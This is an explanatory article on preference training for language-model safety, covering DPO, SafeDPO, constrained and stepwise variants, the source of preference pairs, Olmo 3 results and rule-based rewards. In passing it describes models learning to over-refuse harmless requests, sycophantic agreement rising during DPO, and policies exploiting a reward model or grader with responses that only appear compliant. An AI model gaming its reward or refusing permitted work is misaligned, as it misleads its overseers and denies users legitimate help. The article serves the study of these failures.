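Suppose beta is 0.1 and a preference pair contains a refusal, marked as preferred, and a harmful answer. Under the reference model, the refusal has a log-probability of −20 and the harmful answer −15. Such low values are normal because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. After some training, the policy gives the refusal −18 and the harmful answer −25.

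The refusal's implicit reward is 0.1 × (−18 + 20) = 0.2, and the harmful answer's is 0.1 × (−25 + 15) = −1.0, so the margin is 1.2. The logistic function turns this margin into a probability of 0.77, and the loss is 0.26. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model were identical, so the margin was zero and the loss was 0.69.

The gradient gives the direction and strength of the next update:

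gradient = −β · σ(−m) · [∇ ln π(a) − ∇ ln π(b)]

Moving against this gradient makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. It has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.23, so the pair has less influence as the policy learns it. If training on other pairs had pushed the margin to −1.2 instead, the weight would be 0.77.

This weighting keeps DPO from making the model incoherent. Rafailov and colleagues also trained a model without the weighting, raising the log-probability of preferred responses and lowering that of dispreferred ones. When asked to summarise a Reddit post, that model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over.

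The margin measures change from the reference model, so a positive margin doesn't guarantee that the refusal is the more likely answer. At the start, the harmful answer was about 150 times as likely as the refusal. If the policy had left the refusal at −20 and lowered the harmful answer only to −19, the margin would be 0.4 and the implicit reward would rank the pair correctly, but the policy would still be more likely to write the harmful answer. In the worked example, the refusal is now about 1,100 times as likely as the harmful answer.

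The loss also depends only on the gap between the two changes, so the margin would still be 1.2 if the refusal had fallen to −22 and the harmful answer to −29. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for such a fall in the preferred response's probability.

### What the first experiments tested

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters. The film reviews were meant to be positive, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure how well each algorithm maximised the shared objective. DPO earned more reward than PPO for the same divergence from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

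In the summarisation test, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. On news articles, which neither model had seen in preference training, DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO.

This is good evidence that DPO can optimise the objective, but very weak evidence about safety. The dialogue data came from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, but the researchers asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful. They also had no working PPO model for dialogue. They tried a public one but could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a smaller model with no fine-tuning, so they compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled responses instead.

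### How safety enters through the pairs

The DPO loss has no term for harm, so in standard DPO a developer teaches safety by choosing which pairs to train on and which response in each pair counts as preferred. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to make that choice in *SafeDPO*. They fine-tuned a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a subset of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 27,000 training pairs, and then ran DPO on those pairs under different rules. They evaluated the results mainly with a reward model and a cost model from the Safe RLHF project. They scaled helpfulness so that the fine-tuned model scored 0 before DPO and 10 after DPO on helpfulness labels.

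| How the pairs were ordered | Helpfulness | Safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 45.5% |
| By helpfulness | 10 | 37.6% |
| By helpfulness, without pairs whose preferred response is unsafe | 9.1 | 49.8% |
| By harmlessness | 0.5 | 75.7% |
| By SafeDPO's rule, with a safety margin of 10 | 4.6 | 96.9% |

GPT-4 gave every model a higher safe-response rate but ranked them in the same order.

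Training on helpfulness labels made the model less safe, because annotators in these datasets ranked a workable criminal plan above a vague one. Removing the pairs whose preferred response was unsafe helped only a little. This stopped training the model directly to prefer the harmful answers in those pairs, but it didn't train the model to prefer the safe ones.

Harmlessness labels worked much better for safety and barely changed helpfulness. But if both responses are harmful, as in the pair about breaking into a government database, DPO trains the model to prefer the less harmful set of instructions. If both are safe, it favours the more cautious one, which may be less useful. PKU-SafeRLHF also offers a combined preference, but those labels already reflect how each annotator weighed helpfulness against safety.

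### SafeDPO

SafeDPO combines the helpfulness preference with a safe or unsafe label for each response. It starts from the strict version of the safety constraint, which Safe RLHF relaxed to a limit on the average cost.

Kim and colleagues keep the safety constraint on every response by building it into the reward. A safe response keeps its helpfulness reward, and an unsafe response gets a reward of minus infinity. The best policy then gives every unsafe response zero probability, because the term e^(−∞/β) in its formula is zero. If the reference model refuses 20% of the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer, the best policy always refuses, no matter how helpful the harmful answer is or what value β has.

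Training can't use a reward of minus infinity for unsafe responses, but preference pairs can have the same effect. A safe response is always preferred to an unsafe one, because the difference in reward is infinite. If both responses are safe, the pair keeps its helpfulness preference. Kim and colleagues leave out pairs in which both responses are unsafe, because the best policy gives both zero probability.

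| More helpful response | Less helpful response | What SafeDPO does | Preferred response in training | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Keeps the pair | The more helpful one | No |
| Safe | Unsafe | Keeps the pair | The safe one | Yes |
| Unsafe | Safe | Swaps the pair | The safe one | Yes |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Discards the pair | None | None |

SafeDPO leaves a pair unchanged when a warning about bribery is both safer and more helpful than advice on paying the bribe. If annotators consider the fuller answer about serial killing more helpful than the refusal, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the refusal becomes the preferred response. It discards the pair about the government database.

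After this step the developer runs ordinary DPO. The rule needs no harmlessness rankings, which helps because annotators agree less often on those rankings than on safe and unsafe labels.

The swapped pairs seem to account for most of SafeDPO's improvement over the filtered version of DPO. Without a safety margin, SafeDPO differs from that version only in those pairs, yet Kim and colleagues report that it was already about as safe as the Safe RLHF model they trained. Harmlessness labels should already rank the safe response first in every pair with one safe and one unsafe response, because the annotation rules require it. SafeDPO's advantage over training on those labels therefore probably comes from discarding pairs with two unsafe responses and ordering pairs of safe responses by helpfulness.

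If every response collected for a prompt is unsafe, SafeDPO discards them all, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. These are likely to be the prompts on which it most needs training. The binary label also doesn't distinguish minor harms from severe ones, although PKU-SafeRLHF records severity.

#### The safety margin

The method's one extra setting is the safety margin, Δ (delta). For a pair with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss becomes

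loss = −ln σ(m − Δ)

The weight is unchanged when both responses are safe. In the worked pair, m is 1.2 and ordinary DPO gives a weight of 0.23. Setting Δ to 2 raises the weight to 0.69, and setting Δ to 10 raises it to almost 1. With Δ at 10, training keeps pushing the two responses apart at nearly full strength long after ordinary DPO would have eased off. If beta is 0.1, the weight doesn't fall to a half until the refusal's log-probability has risen by 100 relative to the harmful answer's, compared with 12 so far in the worked pair.

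Kim and colleagues added the same margin to the other versions of DPO to see whether it could replace their rule for the pairs. With Δ at 10, the safe-response rate rose from 38.6% to 51.6% with helpfulness labels and from 50.5% to 62.1% with the filtered pairs. They conclude that the margin is no substitute for reordering. The evidence for this is clear with helpfulness labels but weaker with harmlessness labels, where the rate rose from 76.8% to 93.9%, compared with 97.2% for SafeDPO. SafeDPO was still more helpful, scoring 4.9 against 3.4.

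### What the proofs cover

Kim and colleagues prove that this simple method gives unsafe responses zero probability, but only at the ideal optimum.

They first replace minus infinity with a finite penalty C and ask how large it must be to keep the share of unsafe responses below some tolerance ε. If rewards are bounded, it is enough that

C ≥ (highest reward − lowest reward) + β · ln((1 − δ)/δ) + β · ln((1 − ε)/ε)

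Here δ is the lowest probability, across all prompts, that the reference model responds safely. Suppose rewards have a range of 10, beta is 0.1, δ is at least 1% and the tolerance is 0.1%. A penalty of about 11.2 is then enough. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy approaches the one that satisfies the strict constraint.

The proof needs δ to be above zero. Preference training of this kind multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it cannot produce a refusal whose probability starts at zero. Kim and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a model can always refuse. They are right in theory, and even if safe responses had only a one-in-a-million chance, the penalty in the example would rise only to about 12.1. In practice, a refusal that rare would almost never be sampled, so the pairs for that prompt would almost always contain two unsafe responses, and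 SafeDPO would discard them.

A second proof shows that the rewritten pairs give the same loss as the infinite penalty. This assumes that the safety labels are correct. If an annotator labels a harmless answer unsafe, the rule treats it as infinitely bad and lowers its probability as strongly as it would for a harmful answer. The disagreement among BeaverTails annotators suggests that such mistakes aren't rare.

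The last proof shows that the safety margin doesn't change the optimum. For a mixed pair, the loss shrinks as the margin m grows but never reaches its minimum, because the unsafe response has zero probability only when m is infinite. Subtracting a safety margin of 10 from an infinite m leaves it infinite. But training is finite (Kim and colleagues made three passes over the data), so the result depends on the learning rate, beta, the number of passes and the safety margin.

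A margin of 50 reduced helpfulness, even though in theory it has the same optimum as a margin of zero. With the margin Δ that high, the weight on mixed pairs stays close to 1 throughout training, and the update resembles the unweighted method that left a model repeating "when". Kim and colleagues recommend values of Δ between 0 and 10.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO's margin is a heuristic. They derive a margin by subtracting a finite penalty C from the reward of each unsafe response and working out how the best policy should divide its probability between the two responses in a pair. If a harmful answer's helpfulness reward is 1 higher than a refusal's and C is 10, the refusal's reward is 9 higher after the penalty. One version of their loss has the same formula as SafeDPO's, with C in place of Δ.

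The match isn't exact, because this derivation uses the original helpfulness pairs, while SafeDPO adds the margin after swapping. Once a swap makes the safe response the certain winner, the margin no longer corresponds to a penalty of a particular size. Nguyen and colleagues also swap and discard pairs by the same rule, because they consider training with a very large C numerically unstable. They then use a moderate C and a loss that puts more weight on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Their work makes the margin less arbitrary, but a developer still has to choose its size by experiment.

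### Other changes to the pairs or the loss

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps Safe RLHF's limit on average cost but replaces PPO with DPO. Constrained DPO scores every response in the dataset with trained reward and cost models, relabels the pairs according to reward minus λ times cost, and runs DPO on the new labels. It then estimates the resulting policy's average cost, adjusts λ accordingly, and repeats the relabelling and training. This avoids reinforcement learning but still needs both models, and each new λ requires another run of DPO.

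Liu and colleagues tested constrained DPO on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts with five responses each. Plain DPO raised the average cost from 10.63 to 12.45, again because it learned from helpfulness preferences. With λ at 0.4, constrained DPO lowered the average cost to −0.58, with a reward of 4.26 compared with 6.16 for plain DPO. That average satisfies a limit of zero, but individual costs varied widely. If they followed a bell curve with the reported spread, more than 40% of responses would still have a cost above zero, which counts as harmful. Removing reinforcement learning doesn't solve this problem, because the constraint still applies to the average rather than to each response.

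Another approach is to train for helpfulness and safety one after the other, as SACPO does in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024). SACPO relies on e^((r + λg)/β) being equal to e^(r/β) times e^(λg/β), where g is a safety score. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness first, then use the resulting model as the reference model for safety training, with β divided by λ.

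Suppose the original model refuses 20% of the time, the harmful answer scores 1 point higher on helpfulness, the refusal scores 2 points higher on safety, and beta and λ are both 1. Helpfulness training lowers the refusal rate to 8%, and safety training then raises it to 40%. In the opposite order, the rate rises to 65% and then falls to 40%. Training on both scores at once also gives 40%.

The stages can use different datasets, prompts and algorithms. The equality holds for the ideal optimum, so a real second stage may undo more of the first than the formula implies, and the developer has to find a good λ. Wachi and colleagues also propose adjusting the balance by merging the weights of trained models, which avoids some of the extra training.

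Other variants change the loss but not the safety rule. According to *Suan* (2026), most direct alignment methods fit one general form. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025, the first version of the later conference paper) writes this form as a function of the margin m. DPO uses −ln σ(m), and identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses (m − 1)².

DPO's loss always falls as the margin grows, so if every label favours the same response, training has no natural stopping point. IPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, so it would pull the worked pair back slightly from 1.2. Wachi and colleagues explain that this is meant to keep the reward bounded and so avoid overfitting. It also matters for safety, because the harmful answer keeps some probability. With beta at 0.1 and a margin of 1, the refusal in the worked pair would be about 150 times as likely as the harmful answer, exactly the reverse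 of their starting ratio.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains on single responses marked desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. It compares each response's implicit reward with a reference point, which is beta times the policy's current KL divergence from the reference model. The loss falls as the rewards of desirable responses rise above that point and those of undesirable responses drop below it, and a developer can weight the two kinds differently. KTO could therefore train a model directly on safe and unsafe labels, including those on the pairs that SafeDPO discards. But a safety label doesn't show how helpful a response is, so training only on such labels would not teach a model to prefer a useful safe answer to a flat refusal.

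Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) removes the reference model that DPO uses. It combines supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response with a loss term that raises the odds of that response relative to the dispreferred one. A response's odds are its probability divided by one minus that probability. ORPO merges fine-tuning and preference training into one stage, but the developer can no longer measure change from a fixed model, as DPO does.

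### What the simpler method saves

The practical argument for DPO is easier to check than the theoretical one. Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on the same machine, which had 16 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and timed each.

| | SafeDPO | Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Networks loaded while the policy trains | 2 | 6 |
| Networks updated while the policy trains | 1 | 3 |
| Memory for seven-billion-parameter weights at 16 bits | About 28 GB | About 84 GB |
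| Time to train the reward and cost models | None | 2,243 seconds |
| Time to train the policy | 1,388 seconds | 32,957 seconds |
| Labels needed | Helpfulness preferences and safety labels | The same, plus harmlessness preferences |

SafeDPO took 23 minutes to train and Safe RLHF took almost ten hours, about 25 times as long. Training the two scoring networks accounted for only 6% of the Safe RLHF time. PPO took the rest of the time, because the policy has to generate new responses token by token for the other networks to score. DPO only computes the probabilities of existing responses, which a network can do for all the tokens of a response at once.

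The 25-fold difference comes from the developers of the faster method, who ran Safe RLHF with a batch size of 8 to avoid running out of memory. A better-tuned implementation might narrow the gap. The times also leave out label collection and the supervised fine-tuning that both methods used. Still, no plausible tuning would eliminate the difference, since most of it comes from sampling.

Kim and colleagues counted networks but didn't measure memory, so the figures in the table are multiples of 14 gigabytes. Both methods actually use more memory than this, and the gap between them is wider, because networks in training need extra memory and DPO trains one instead of three. Neither the reference model nor the pairs change during training, so a developer can save more memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training starts. The reference model then doesn't have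 to stay in memory.

DPO also has fewer settings to get wrong. SafeDPO has a safety margin, beta, and the usual settings for fine-tuning. Safe RLHF needs learning rates and training lengths for two scoring networks, a learning rate for the critics, PPO's clipping limit, a weight for the supervised data, the cost limit, and a starting value and speed for λ. Rafailov and colleagues got their results with almost no tuning, using a beta of 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation. A small laboratory can repeat a 23-minute run with several margins and random seeds, but it may be able to do only one ten-hour run.

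These savings depend on a fixed set of responses. In the original procedure, the reference model writes both responses in each pair, so the pairs resemble what the policy would produce at the start of training. Public datasets usually contain responses from some other model, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend that developers who use one first fine-tune their own model on the preferred responses and use the result as the reference model. This reduces the initial mismatch, but the policy moves away from the pairs as it learns, and DPO has no way to collect new ones.

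## The view that the source of the responses matters more

Comparing DPO on a public dataset with PPO changes the source of the responses and the labeller as well as the loss. PPO trains the policy on its own responses, scored by a reward model, while the dataset contains responses from other sources, ranked by people. Researchers who hold the third view think that the source and the labeller explain much of what others credit to the algorithm. If they are right, a developer who gets poor results from DPO should change the pairs before giving up on it.

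### What counts as on-policy

Strictly, a response is on-policy only if the policy wrote it with its current weights. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* (2025) uses this definition, which makes almost all DPO off-policy, since the first update changes the policy but not the pairs. By contrast, *P²-DPO* (2026), which deals with hallucination in models that read images, counts a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than a tiny probability, regardless of its source. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) applies "off-policy" to responses that the model wrote just before training. Many people would call those responses on-policy, so "self-generated" is a clearer term for them.

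The DPO loss doesn't depend on how the responses were produced, which *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) counts as an advantage. The same paper adds that no theory guarantees how much a fall in this loss will raise the expected reward. The loss can fall a long way while the policy's behaviour barely changes, especially if the policy would never write the preferred response.

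### Why an unlikely refusal teaches less

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If a refusal has a perplexity of 2, each token was on average as hard to predict as a coin flip, while a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to a choice among 20 equally likely options. For a 30-token refusal, these perplexities correspond to log-probabilities of about −21 and −90.

Suppose the model wrote the refusal with a log-probability of −21, a person wrote the one at −90, and each is preferred to the same harmful answer. Training raises the log-probability of each refusal by 20 and leaves that of the harmful answer unchanged. With a beta of 0.1, the margin is then 2 in both pairs, the loss on each has fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, and the weight on each has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. By DPO's measure, the policy has learned both pairs equally well. But the model's own refusal now has a log-probability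 of −1, so the policy writes it more than a third of the time, while it will practically never write the human's refusal, which is still at −70.

Training would have to add another 69 to make the human-written refusal equally likely. The margin would then be 8.9 and the weight about 0.0001, so DPO would have almost stopped learning from the pair long before that point.

*P²-DPO* goes further, arguing that the gradient for such a response vanishes because its probability under the reference model is close to zero. That can't be true at the start of training, when every pair has a weight of one half, however unlikely its responses are. The gradient fades only as the policy changes, but for an improbable response it fades too early to be of much use.

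The policy can't make whole human-written refusals likely, but it can still learn from these pairs what many of the refusals have in common, such as an apologetic opening. Making an opening of a few tokens likely takes only a small change to the policy, and the same opening fits any prompt. "I am sorry, but I cannot" works as a reply to a question about killing a Python process just as well as to one about killing a person. A model that learns the opening without the reason for it will refuse harmless requests too.

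### Human-written and self-generated refusals

Developers at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, ran into this problem while training a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of building safety pairs for DPO. In the first, the preferred response was a refusal written by a person, and the rejected response was the fine-tuned model's own answer. In the second, the preferred response was a refusal from the same fine-tuned model, which a system prompt had made refuse.

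The human-written refusals had high perplexity under the model. Training towards them inflated its refusal rate and caused catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities it had learned earlier. Training towards self-generated refusals taught the model to refuse unsafe requests without either effect, and the team adopted them.

This is close to the ideal test, since the model and the loss stayed the same, but Li and colleagues state the result in only a few sentences and give no refusal rates or measure of forgetting. In their example, the two kinds of refusal also differ in how specific they are. When a user asks how to create a computer virus, the human-written refusal apologises, says it can't answer for now and invites another question. The self-generated one explains what a virus does, mentions that spreading one is illegal, and recommends antivirus software and backups. The human-written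 text would fit any prompt, so it may have caused over-refusal because it was generic. If so, specific refusals written by people might have done no harm.

### "More is Less"

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, ran a much larger comparison and published the numbers. They fine-tuned six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF. They then ran DPO with beta at 0.1 and three passes over the data. Every run used the same 10,000 safety prompts, and only the response pairs changed.

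To measure safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Averaging their results over the six models gives the following:

| Preferred response | Dispreferred response | Who compared the two | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's human-preferred response | The model's own | Nobody | 56.5% |
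| A larger model's | The model's own | Nobody | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o's | The model's own | Nobody | 53.8% |
| Best from six small models | Worst from the same six | A reward model | 28.3% |
| The dataset's human-preferred response | The dataset's dispreferred response | Human annotators | 25.7% |
| Best from eleven models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same eleven | A reward model | 22.2% |
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | A reward model | 14.3% |

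Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate of successful attacks for all six models, although some of the differences were tiny. For one Mistral model, 3 attacks in 100 succeeded after training on self-generated pairs, compared with 5 in 100 after training on pairs from the pool of eleven models. The source of the pairs mattered much less for general ability. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues built sets of pairs in the same ways from 10,000 general prompts. Each model's average score on five standard tests of knowledge and common sense was about the same whichever set it was trained on.

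Wang and colleagues conclude that models learn safety best from their own outputs, but labelling probably explains most of the difference between the methods. The largest gap in the table is between pairs that somebody labelled by comparing the two responses and pairs that nobody compared. In the three worst methods, the model's own response is always the dispreferred one. These models had already trained on safety data, so some of their responses must have been good refusals, and DPO made those refusals less likely. The pairs in the original dataset came from other models, yet they did more than twice as well as pairs with the same preferred responses and the model's own text as the dispreferred response. Authorship probably explains the smaller gap among the labelled methods, between the one at 14% and the others at 22% to 28%.

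An obvious way to separate the two is to pair GPT-4o's response with the model's own and use a reward model to pick the better one. Wang and colleagues describe this variant, but their full table of safety results leaves out its results. The table also omits the models' results before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the worst pairs made the models less safe or merely failed to help.

The researchers' explanation is that mixed pairs let a model learn to tell the sources apart instead of learning what makes a response safe. A simple linear classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on those pairs fell to nearly zero within a few steps. On self-generated pairs, the classifier's scores overlapped and the loss fell slowly. The safest models came from pairs whose responses were moderately easy to separate, presumably because two responses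 that are nearly impossible to tell apart carry little information about safety.

A shortcut certainly existed, but nobody has shown which one the models learned. Wang and colleagues tried to remove the likely candidates from the pairs that compared human-preferred responses with the model's own. Matching the lengths of the two responses changed the attack success rate from 51% to 49%. Keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant gave a rate of 53%, and removing stray formatting gave 60%.

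Wang and colleagues didn't test for over-refusal, so the safest models may also have refused harmless requests. They also reported a cruder measure, which counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a stock refusal phrase. By that measure, the pool of eleven models matched or beat self-generated pairs on all six models, with an average attack success rate of 36% against 54%. This is a poor test of safety because a model can decline without using a stock phrase. Still, the result fits the idea that models learn the wording of refusals more from other models' responses than from their own.

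### Iterative DPO

As the policy changes, the pairs it generated earlier become less representative of what it now writes. Iterative DPO replaces them in rounds. In each round, the latest policy writes several responses to each prompt, a labeller (usually a reward model) picks a better and a worse one, and the developer runs DPO on the new pairs. The developer can keep the original reference model throughout or replace it with the latest policy. Replacing it lets the model move further from where it began.

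This makes it hard to say where DPO ends and reward-model RLHF begins:

| Method | Who writes the responses | Who ranks or scores them | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF | Other models, long before training | Human annotators | DPO |
| DPO on self-generated pairs | The same model, just before training | Usually a reward model | DPO |
| Iterative DPO | The policy, afresh in each round | Usually a reward model | DPO |
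| Safe RLHF | The policy, throughout training | Reward and cost models | PPO |

If each round uses a single batch of prompts, iterative DPO samples and scores responses about as often as PPO. Unlike PPO, it has no critic and uses only the order of the scores, not their size. But it needs the reward model and sampling that the original DPO avoided, so the policy may learn to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

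The choice of which two sampled responses to pair can also affect the results. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* sampled six responses per prompt and found several cases in which DPO did better with two picked at random than with the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, even though the reward model is least likely to have the order of those two wrong. The experimenters tuned the source of the pairs for each algorithm, along with whether to fine-tune on the preferred responses first. Anyone who compares algorithms on one fixed set of pairs may be measuring which algorithm suits that set.

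The source of the responses probably matters more to DPO than to PPO. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier work in which a mismatch between the training data and the model's original domain hurt DPO more than PPO.

### When a model's own responses are not enough

Sampling more responses from a model provides safe examples to train on only if the model sometimes responds safely, which SafeDPO requires of its reference model. Bilibili's developers use a system prompt to make refusals common while they collect data. They leave the prompt out during training, so the model learns to refuse without it.

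Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, use the same device, a safety prompt, in training that scores the model's responses instead of comparing pairs. On difficult prompts, an unsafe model may produce only unsafe responses, and then the scores provide no training signal. With the safety prompt, the model produces some safe responses to reward. They remove the safety prompt when they test the model.

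The best kind of data may also depend on the stage of training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM* argues that a model's needs change during preference training, and notes that some developers begin with off-policy pairs and only later switch to the model's own (on-policy) responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns, citing earlier studies, that relying too heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and cause performance to drop sharply. Training a model on its own responses is therefore a bad idea if it has no sense of what to refuse, but reasonable once it has some.

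### What developers report

Meta's published accounts of Llama show how the practice changed. For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used them to select good responses for further fine-tuning and then to run PPO. For Llama 3, in 2024, it replaced PPO with DPO, which it found needed less compute for large models and worked better for instruction following. But Meta ran DPO in several rounds, mostly on recent comparisons between responses from its latest models, and kept a reward model to select responses for fine-tuning. According to the third view, these are the most important parts of the method, and a description that mentions only DPO omits them.

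Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) give a far more complete account of a newer family of models in *Olmo 3*. The Allen Institute for AI released the training data, code and checkpoints from each stage for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly, while Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning first. Both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, so the institute used both kinds of method.

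Its DPO pairs break most of the advice above. For about half of the Instruct pairs, Alibaba's Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred response and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote the dispreferred one. Nobody compared the two, because the developers assumed that the bigger model's answer was better. They call this delta learning, the idea that the difference in quality between two responses matters more than the quality of either. They had good reason to try it, because further fine-tuning on Qwen3 32B's responses made the Think model worse, but pairing the same responses with much weaker ones made them useful again.

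For most of the remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of models. The first version didn't work. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that the preferred and dispreferred responses differed too little on average because most of the models in the pool were very capable. They fixed the problem by always including weak models and using the worst response as the dispreferred one. Wang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, though Ettinger and colleagues were trying to improve general ability, not safety.

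About 10% of the prompts in the Instruct DPO data concern safety. The reinforcement learning prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no safety category. Latif and colleagues later tested the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints with 1,200 hazardous prompts from a benchmark called AILuminate, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge:

| Checkpoint (7B) | Instruct: developers' safety score | Instruct: unsafe answers | Think: developers' safety score | Think: unsafe answers |
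|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Not given | 35.4% | Not given | 35.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 89.5 | 4.8% | 65.8 | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 89.9 | 8.9% | 67.7 | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 87.6 | 9.8% | 70.7 | 15.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the safety improvement. This is some evidence against the claim that models learn safety best from their own outputs, because DeepSeek R1 wrote the safety responses that the Think model imitated. Imitating another model's refusals seems to be an effective way to make refusals likely in the first place, though the best data for later stages may be different.

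DPO then made both models less safe in the outside test. The developers' own scores for the 7B models don't show this decline, though their score for the 32B Instruct model fell from 92.1 to 88.9 at the same stage. The rise in the unsafe rate is probably real. When Latif and colleagues ran the fine-tuned Instruct model a second time, its unsafe rate was 5.4% instead of 4.8%, a much smaller change than the rise to 8.9% after DPO. The unsafe rates also rose after DPO on SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful prompts.

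One explanation is the source of the preference pairs. On a harmful prompt, the delta-learning rule labels the larger model's response as preferred even if the smaller model's is safer. Another is that nine in ten prompts had nothing to do with safety, and training on them taught the model to give fuller answers. Nobody has retrained Olmo 3 with different safety pairs to find out which explanation is right.

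Such a test exists for a related fault, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that this tendency more than doubled in the 7B model during DPO. When the experimenters trained the same fine-tuned model on each kind of pair separately, the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than the GPT-judged ones. The algorithm was the same both times, so the difference came from the data.

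Olmo 3 also provides evidence that training a model on its own responses isn't enough to make it safe. The institute trained five versions by reinforcement learning straight from the base model, so each learned entirely from its own text. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, compared with 10.3% for the version trained on precise instructions and 55.7% for the version trained on general chat. The five versions differ in both prompts and rewards, so it isn't clear which made the general chat version less safe. But a reward for good answers to general questions doesn't obviously encourage refusals.

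### Scoring against written rules

A reward model fitted to comparisons learns a standard that nobody has written down. Developers can instead write the standard first and have a language model grade responses against it. The policy still learns from its own responses, as in PPO with a reward model, but the score is based on a text that people can read and edit.

OpenAI described one version, called rule-based rewards, in 2024. Its researchers wrote short statements that are true or false of a response, such as that it contains an apology, judges the user or provides disallowed content. A language model estimates whether each statement is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates gives a score. PPO then maximises that score together with the score from an ordinary helpfulness reward model.

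Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published later that year for its reasoning models, puts the safety policy itself into training. A model with the relevant policy text in its prompt reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. A judge model, which also has the policy, filters out the poor examples. The developers remove the policy text from the prompts and fine-tune the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason from them. Reinforcement learning follows, with the judge scoring new answers against the policy. The fine-tuning step resembles Bilibili's method, since in both cases the model generates safe responses with help and then learns to produce them without it. (OpenAI's later safe-completion training also rewards the policy for the help it gives within the rules.)

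The rubric that Latif and colleagues wrote shows how such a score works in detail. For a harmful request, a grader rates the answer and the visible reasoning separately, from 1 for no harmful help to 5 for complete harmful help. The reward is

0.75 × (5 − answer grade)/4 + 0.25 × (5 − reasoning grade)/4

For a harmful request, a refusal scores 1 if the model's reasoning contains nothing harmful and 0.75 if the reasoning works out complete harmful instructions. A response that gives full instructions in both the reasoning and the answer scores 0. For a harmless request, the reward rises from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully helpful answer. The rubric therefore penalises over-refusal, since a model that refuses everything would average only 0.5 on an even mix of harmful and harmless requests.

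Latif and colleagues used this reward and only 30 training prompts to make a small reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, safer. The model fulfilled 38.5% of harmful requests before training and 19.0% afterwards, as scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, although they caution that the two measurements may not have used matching settings. They trained it with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards the ones that score well. They also ran GRPO, which can use the same reward.

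With written rules, developers can change a policy by editing the text instead of collecting new annotations. Critics can also read a rule and object to it, which is hard to do with the weights of a reward model. But the grader that applies the rules is itself a learned model, and developers may well have trained it on human comparisons. It can apply a rule wrongly or give a high score to a response that only appears to follow it, and the rules cover only what the people who wrote them thought of.

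### What the leading laboratories do not publish

Outsiders can't examine the leading closed models the way Latif and colleagues examined Olmo 3. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish safety evaluations of their finished models and sometimes papers on their methods, but they generally don't release the preference pairs, reward models or checkpoints between training stages for their current flagships. OpenAI developed deliberative alignment and published a paper on it, but outsiders can't tell from the paper how much of a current model's safety comes from that method, from ordinary fine-tuning or from filters around the model, or who wrote the responses at each stage.

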